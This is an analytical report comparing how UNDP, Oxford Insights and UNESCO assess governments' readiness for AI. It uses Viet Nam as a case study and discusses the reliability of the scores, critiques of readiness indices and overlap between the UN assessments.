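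The participants also differed, which can affect the scores. According to UNDP's *Artificial intelligence for more efficient and transparent public administration*, the Montenegrin exercise aimed to assess the public sector's capacity to introduce AI. Guatemala's workshop included technology and finance companies, universities and civil society groups. A company that has tried to obtain data from a ministry may judge data sharing more harshly than the official responsible for it, and neither view is necessarily wrong.

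Colombia and Montenegro can be compared more fairly, because both used the original pillars. Their scores still depend partly on how well informed each group of officials was, and on whether the same external indices covered both countries. The Latin American AI Index, which UNDP used for Colombia, does not cover Montenegro. A difference of half a point could easily come from the method. For ranking countries, a government would do better to use a composite index built from the same indicators for every country.

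The scores are more useful for following one country over time, provided that UNDP keeps the pillars, questions and mix of respondents the same. Within a single assessment, they can also show which areas deserve a closer look. Ethics had the lowest score in Montenegro and Bhutan, and regulation and ethics had the lowest rating in Guatemala. This suggests that governments often build networks and train staff before they decide who is responsible when an AI system causes harm, although it does not prove that the three countries are equally weak.

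### The review of 26 assessments

In July 2026, UNDP brought its assessments together in *Reading AI Readiness Backwards*, which looked for patterns in how AI was spreading through governments, markets and institutions. It did not rank the countries, combine their scores or review them one by one. This was a sensible choice because the scores depend so much on the framework and the participants. An average across 26 countries would have mixed two sets of pillars and many kinds of workshop.

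The review covers every assessment completed by the time it was written, so UNDP did not pick the countries to suit its argument. Because the countries are not a representative sample, the review can show that a problem occurs in very different places, but not how common it is worldwide.

UNDP's Montenegro office said in May 2025 that over 30 countries had applied the method, but 14 months later UNDP counted completed assessments in only 26. The earlier figure probably included assessments that were planned or still under way.

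The review's central finding is that unmanaged adoption is now a bigger risk than slow adoption. UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend* describes the same pattern, in which AI often enters institutions through software platforms, procurement, vendors' tools and everyday use before anyone has set up ways to govern or evaluate it. For example, a ministry may renew a software contract and receive a new version with an AI assistant, which staff begin using without the ministry ever having decided to adopt AI.

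UNDP's country examples show several areas where a government can regain some control. In Trinidad and Tobago, procurement proved a practical way to steer AI, since a buyer can set conditions before signing a contract. In Rwanda, UNDP's work on trust and safety showed that institutions needed to coordinate better on AI risks and clarify who should act when a problem arises. Malawi's assessment linked possible uses of AI to the data management, skills, computing power and safe testing they would require.

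A survey of 60 economies, reported in the World Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, similarly found that government use of AI is often informal and limited to individual tasks, and that access is outpacing official guidance. The World Bank calls this "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without their employer's knowledge or approval. Montenegro's officials who have ChatGPT accounts fit this description well, as do the many Bhutanese civil servants who reported using generative AI without training.

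### What this means for a readiness assessment

UNDP argues that readiness still matters once adoption is under way. By that argument, a low score is much more urgent for a government that already uses AI to make decisions about people. Suppose two governments each score 1.4 for ethics. One uses almost no AI, so it still has time to write rules. The other has bought a system that screens benefit claims, so people may already be losing money because of decisions they cannot challenge.

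The user pillar does not fully distinguish the two cases, because it mainly measures a government's capacity to adopt AI, and a ministry with very little capacity can still buy a finished system. A ministry without developers may even be more likely to buy one, and less able to notice when it fails.

If one missing condition is enough to hold a country back, as UNDP's new argument implies, averages are also less useful, because strength elsewhere does not make up for what is missing. For example, Guatemala's 4G coverage cannot replace the specialists it needs to oversee AI systems. An assessment based on this argument would start with the missing condition and explain what depends on it, and might not need an overall score.

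It would also need different questions. Asking whether a country has an AI strategy is useful before its government adopts AI, but afterwards the government needs to know which systems its ministries use, who supplies them, where the data goes, and whether it could change supplier. Some officials won't be able to answer these questions in a survey because they don't know that their software contains AI. Contracts, software inventories and records of complaints would be better sources, but collecting them would take longer than a workshop, and some ministries and vendors would resist.

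The original measures still matter, because a government needs skilled staff and reliable data to control AI as much as to introduce it. UNDP also has a modest aim for most countries, which is that they have enough capability of their own to make real choices about AI without having to be self-sufficient in technology. For some small states, that could be a better goal than the "transformational" phase.

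UNDP also has an institutional interest in arguing that readiness still matters after governments adopt AI, because every government then remains a possible client, including those it has already assessed. If readiness mattered only before adoption, demand for assessments would shrink as AI spread. The argument may still be right, and the World Bank's survey supports its main premise. But a second assessment would be worth a government's time only if it examined the AI already in use. Montenegro's ministries could start listing that AI themselves by going through their current software contracts.

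## Viet Nam: one country measured by three instruments

UNDP's assessment has two well-known counterparts. Oxford Insights ranks countries every year in its Government AI Readiness Index, and UNESCO uses its Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) to examine one country at a time, with a focus on ethics. All three cover Viet Nam, so they can be compared directly.

### UNDP's findings and the 87 per cent figure

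In April 2025, UNDP published an assessment of Viet Nam that it carried out with its local partner, the Institute for Policy Studies and Media Development (IPS). The assessment covers the same topics as the three original pillars. UNDP's *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment (AILA)* (2025) lists gaps including limited access to data and weak safeguards. UNDP announced the results without scores or maturity phases.

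Among other things, UNDP proposed a national AI strategy. Viet Nam already had one that runs to 2030, so UNDP probably meant an improved version. At a seminar that UNDP and IPS held in Hanoi on 18 March, an official from the Ministry of Science and Technology said that the ministry was revising the existing strategy, according to The Hanoi Times' *Vietnam's ministry revamps AI strategy to enhance public sector efficiency*. As in Sri Lanka, work on the strategy had begun before UNDP published its findings.

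UNDP's *Viet Nam Accelerates AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2025) summarises the seminar's more detailed account of the problems. Public bodies held a great deal of data, but in separate systems that rarely connected. They employed few AI specialists and so depended heavily on private companies. The law and technical standards were incomplete, especially on data management and ethics, and budgets were tight. Nguyen and Nyoni had already reported in November 2024 that officials and companies struggled to pay for AI research and projects. Vietnamese venture capital funds preferred consumer products, which left less money for start-ups selling to other organisations.

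The main success was a virtual assistant that judges use to find past verdicts and summarise documents. The courts began building it in 2022, using older AI methods than those behind ChatGPT. A member of the research team said it cut judges' workload by up to 30 per cent, and that preparing a simple judgment for publication now took minutes instead of a day. The assistant draws on more than 160,000 legal documents and over a million rulings, according to VOV's *Public sector in Vietnam holds great potential for AI adoption*. Few ministries have so many of their own documents in one place, which may be why the courts succeeded where others had trouble.

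The most striking number from the seminar is much less reliable. The state news outlet VietnamPlus reported in *Report flags gaps in Vietnam's AI push in public sector* that 87 per cent of public-sector projects with an AI component "remain dormant", and that 70 per cent of surveyed businesses and organisations rated their AI efforts as minimally effective. It attributed both figures to the report IPS presented that day.

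That report was probably not the assessment itself. IPS and UNDP had also carried out a separate study in 2024, which IPS's *A Quick Review of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Government Agencies in Vietnam* (2025) summarises. The quick review relied mainly on over 30 interviews with central and local agencies, businesses and AI experts, and VietnamPlus described the same method. UNDP also uploaded the Vietnamese text of the review as a separate file on 21 April, ten days after it published the assessment. The confusion began with the organisers' invitation, IPS's *AI Landscape Assessment (AILA) for the Public Sector in Vietnam* (2025), which presented the seminar report as the AILA.

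VietnamPlus did not explain what the researchers had counted. The 87 per cent figure could mean 13 dormant projects out of 15, or 870 out of 1,000. "Dormant" could describe an unused system, a pilot that ended or a plan that never received money, and each would need a different remedy. The 70 per cent figure has a similar problem, because IPS describes interviews and documents but no survey of businesses. UNDP left both numbers out of its account of the seminar. The general finding that agencies use AI little and that many applications do not fit their needs has better support, but neither percentage is a sound baseline for measuring progress.

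### Oxford Insights' ranking

The 2025 edition of the Oxford Insights index, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), covers 195 countries. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The new one has a broader question: "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" To answer it, the consultancy combines 69 indicators, grouped into 14 dimensions and six pillars:

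- policy capacity, meaning a clear national policy with resources behind it
- governance, which covers principles and rules that protect people's rights
- AI infrastructure, including computing power and data
- public sector adoption, from testing AI to using it widely
- development and diffusion, which concerns the AI industry, skilled people and use across the economy
- resilience, or how well the government manages the social, economic, environmental and security effects.

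Oxford Insights builds the index mainly from existing data, so it can cover almost every country without asking each government to take part. But the index may miss work that a government does not publicise. Iida and colleagues acknowledge this for China, which they placed 8th but believe should rank higher. They cite limited transparency about government initiatives and restricted access to data on how organisations there use AI.

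Viet Nam ranked 59th when Nguyen and Nyoni wrote in November 2024, behind Singapore and Thailand. It did well on the indicators for government vision. In an earlier edition, it rose 14 places and scored 51.82 out of 100, above the global average of 47.72 for the first time. An official at the science ministry attributed the rise to the publication of the national AI strategy, according to VnExpress' *Vietnam climbs 14 places in AI readiness ranking*.

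### UNESCO's methodology

UNESCO's tool has a formal mandate that the other two lack. In 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, and paragraph 49 commits the organisation to developing a readiness assessment for interested countries. UNESCO launched the RAM in December 2022. Its five dimensions cover law and regulation, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure.

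The questions are both quantitative and qualitative. A team can often answer the quantitative ones from public datasets, and may use local statistics if an international dataset leaves the country out, even when this makes comparison harder. A government can't satisfy the qualitative questions just by publishing an AI strategy. After asking whether a country has one, UNESCO asks ten more questions, including whether the strategy has a budget, whether it provides for monitoring, and whether anyone has assessed how well it works.

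Viet Nam's Ministry of Science and Technology led the country's RAM, which began in August 2024. UNESCO's methodology calls for an independent consultant or research organisation, supported by a group of national stakeholders. UNESCO reports that in Viet Nam, experts from policy research institutions and government agencies did the work. It credits the strong public-sector presence with securing the government's ownership of the process, but this also meant that officials helped to assess a field that their own ministries run.

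The science minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, spoke at the report's launch on 27 October 2025 (Truong, 2025). UNESCO found strong progress in AI governance and called for closer attention to ethics, to keep AI inclusive, fair and centred on people. Jonathan Baker, UNESCO's representative in Viet Nam, said that completing the assessment showed "strong political will", according to The Hanoi Times.

| | UNDP's assessment | Oxford Insights' index | UNESCO's RAM |
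|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find gaps in a government's ability to use, promote and regulate AI | Rank governments by how well they can harness AI for the public | Help a country apply the 2021 Recommendation |
| Who answers | Officials, and people chosen for their knowledge | Oxford Insights' researchers | A consultant or research team, with national stakeholders |
| Data | Survey, interviews, documents, global indicators | 69 indicators, mainly from existing data | Written answers and public statistics |
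| Ranking | No | Yes | No |
| Output | Country report, usually with scores | Global report and league table | Country report and roadmap |
| Repeatability | Possible, but pillars and participants change | Yearly, but the 2025 redesign limits comparison with earlier editions | Possible with the same published questions, given money and a willing government |

### Where the verdicts agree and differ

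All three give Viet Nam credit for ambition. Oxford Insights scored its vision highly, and UNDP used the same phrase as Baker, "strong political will", when it recalled its own findings in *AI could widen global inequalities* (2025). The national strategy and the policies that followed it are public, and any assessor would count them, so these are not three independent confirmations.

UNDP and UNESCO also agree that ethics needs more work. A single overall rank hides this, because good infrastructure or a strong technology industry can offset weak safeguards in the score.

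They differ most in tone. UNESCO mainly reported progress, while the UNDP and IPS seminar focused on disconnected data, scarce specialists and AI systems that did not suit the agencies using them. This is partly because UNESCO studied the institutions and rules of the whole country, and IPS asked what happened when particular agencies tried to use AI. A country can improve its laws quickly while its ministries' databases stay as they were. It also matters that the science ministry, which is responsible for much of AI policy, led UNESCO's exercise.

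Events since then support both accounts. Viet Nam was putting a new AI law into effect by September 2026, according to Viet Nam News' *AI in public service*, so the seminar's finding of an incomplete legal framework is at least partly out of date. But the practical problems persisted. VietNamNet's *Hanoi, HCMC officials reveal hurdles to AI adoption in government* reported that fragmented data, unclear audit rules and reluctant civil servants were still holding back AI adoption in both city governments in late 2026.

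### Rankings and country diagnostics

The first advantage of a ranking is that it covers more countries. Oxford Insights assessed 195 countries in one edition, while UNDP had completed 26 assessments in about three years. A government that nobody has studied in depth can still use the ranking to find its weakest pillar and a neighbour that does better. A yearly index can also show that a country is falling behind, which a single UNDP report cannot.

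Ranks from different years are comparable only if the method stays the same. China rose from 23rd in 2024 to 8th in 2025, when Oxford Insights changed its question and its pillars. The consultancy attributes the rise to growing evidence of China's strength, and China's AI industry did advance, but the ranks alone don't show how much of the rise, if any, came from the redesign. The same is true of any change in Viet Nam's rank between those two editions.

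Rankings also put pressure on governments. A minister may find a headline about falling behind Thailand harder to ignore than a long report. This pressure is useful only when the index rewards something the country needs.

A country diagnostic can identify causes that an index built from published data would probably miss. At the Hanoi seminar, the UNDP policy analyst Do Thanh Huyen said that leaders' limited understanding of AI led to low investment in staff and infrastructure. In response, UNDP planned training at the Ho Chi Minh National Academy of Politics.

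The other argument for diagnostics is that officials are more likely to act on findings they helped to produce. Viet Nam offers limited evidence for this. Experts at the seminar described two options: narrow AI systems for particular sectors, which are cheap and can use existing data, and basic research with large models, which costs far more. They advised the public sector to adopt AI selectively. In June 2026, Viet Nam News' *AI expected to contribute 6% of Việt Nam's GDP by 2030* described a draft of a new national strategy with goals of five Vietnamese-language AI models, 250,000 GPUs (the chips that train and run AI) and at least 500,000 trained AI workers. The government may still follow the experts' advice inside its ministries, but its national goals are closer to the expensive option.

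### Criticisms of readiness indices

In *Are we ready for AI?* (2025), the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati set out the main case against readiness indices in a comparison of seven. He calculated how closely the scores of five major indices matched. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, the average was 0.47. It fell to 0.33 when he added two newer indices on AI governance and responsible AI. Estonia, for example, was 5th in the International Monetary Fund's index and 32nd in one by Tortoise Media.

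Indices can disagree without being flawed, because an index of start-ups and an index of public administration should rank different countries first. Levy Yeyati's better evidence is that the indices' measures of innovation and research cover similar ground, yet their average agreement was only 0.58. He accepts that differences in dates and country coverage explain some of this. The Oxford Insights index does better than most, with an agreement of 0.93 with the IMF's. The index of responsible AI barely agrees with any of the others, so a good rank for readiness is weak evidence of safeguards.

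Levy Yeyati traces the disagreement to five problems, and UNDP's assessment shares several of them. The first is that the indices define readiness differently. UNDP's own assessments also differ in this way, because UNDP changed the pillars between the early and later ones.

He also argues that indices measure what is easy to measure and miss things like informal innovation. This is less of a problem for UNDP because it can ask people about things that no dataset covers. But it also uses global indicators, and its later summary of Viet Nam's strengths relied on near-universal 4G coverage, the rollout of 5G and a higher place in a global e-government ranking. All of these are easy to count, and the last comes from an index. UNDP's tool also gives weight to documents. For example, it counted the lack of a strategy against Montenegro. Of the three instruments, UNESCO's has the best protection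 against rewarding a strategy that exists only on paper, because it asks ten follow-up questions.

Delay, the third problem Levy Yeyati raises, is worse for UNDP than for Oxford Insights. Oxford Insights publishes every year, but a UNDP report isn't updated until a government asks for a new one. Viet Nam's new AI law shows how quickly part of such a report can go out of date.

His objection to measuring rich and poor countries by the same standard applies less to the UNDP assessment. Its pillars are the same everywhere, but a local partner such as IPS can concentrate on what matters in its own country.

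The last criticism is that governments "invest for the index", spending on visible things such as strategies and showcase institutions to climb the table. Some do treat rank as a goal in itself. Under its national strategy, Viet Nam aims to rank among the top three countries in Southeast Asia and the top 50 in the world for AI research and development by 2030. Alalaq (2025), in *The Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index (GARI)*, likewise responds to Iraq's 133rd place by urging faster work to raise it. Setting such goals doesn't prove that a government has wasted money on them, and training researchers to improve a country's rank still leaves it with more trained researchers.

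UNDP does not publish a ranking, so governments have less reason to behave in this way. But its assessment creates other incentives. A government can press for softer wording when it reviews the draft, or welcome a poor result that helps to attract donors. An index compiled by outsiders avoids most of these pressures because the ranked country does not write or review the text.

Levy Yeyati's proposed remedy is to combine a common baseline for all countries with a flexible assessment that each country can adapt to its own priorities. A government can get something close to this today by using the Oxford Insights index for comparison and a UNDP or UNESCO assessment for detail.

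### Two UN assessments of the same government

It is harder to see why a country would need both UN assessments. According to the IGF summary, participant Jingbo Huang asked at the 2023 session how UNDP's tool fitted with those of the OECD, Singapore and others. In Viet Nam, UNESCO's assessment began in August 2024, and UNDP's was under way by that November. Both covered law, skills, data, infrastructure and ethics, and both involved the science ministry in some way. Guatemala has also had an assessment from each organisation.

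The UNESCO and UNDP assessments overlap only partly. UNESCO also covers culture, the environment, health and labour markets, which UNDP's original pillars cover little or not at all. UNDP looks more closely at how the administration itself uses AI, and its country offices can later support specific projects. In Viet Nam, for instance, UNDP was developing a chatbot to guide people through 15 essential administrative procedures.

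In practice, though, UNESCO's work can produce much the same findings as UNDP's. UNESCO is the listed author of the April 2025 draft of Bangladesh's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), whose title is almost identical to that of UNDP's Bhutan report. Digital Watch's *Bangladesh unveils national roadmap for ethical AI development* lists poor connectivity, limited computing capacity and weak data protection among the gaps when Bangladesh launched its national readiness report. All three would fit easily into a UNDP assessment.

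Duplication mainly takes up time in a small administration, because the same few officials may have to explain the same data systems to two UN teams and then reconcile two lists of recommendations. UNDP and UNESCO could reduce this duplication by collecting the shared facts once. UNESCO's published questions would be a good starting point for law and policy, and UNDP could then concentrate its interviews on how ministries buy and use AI.
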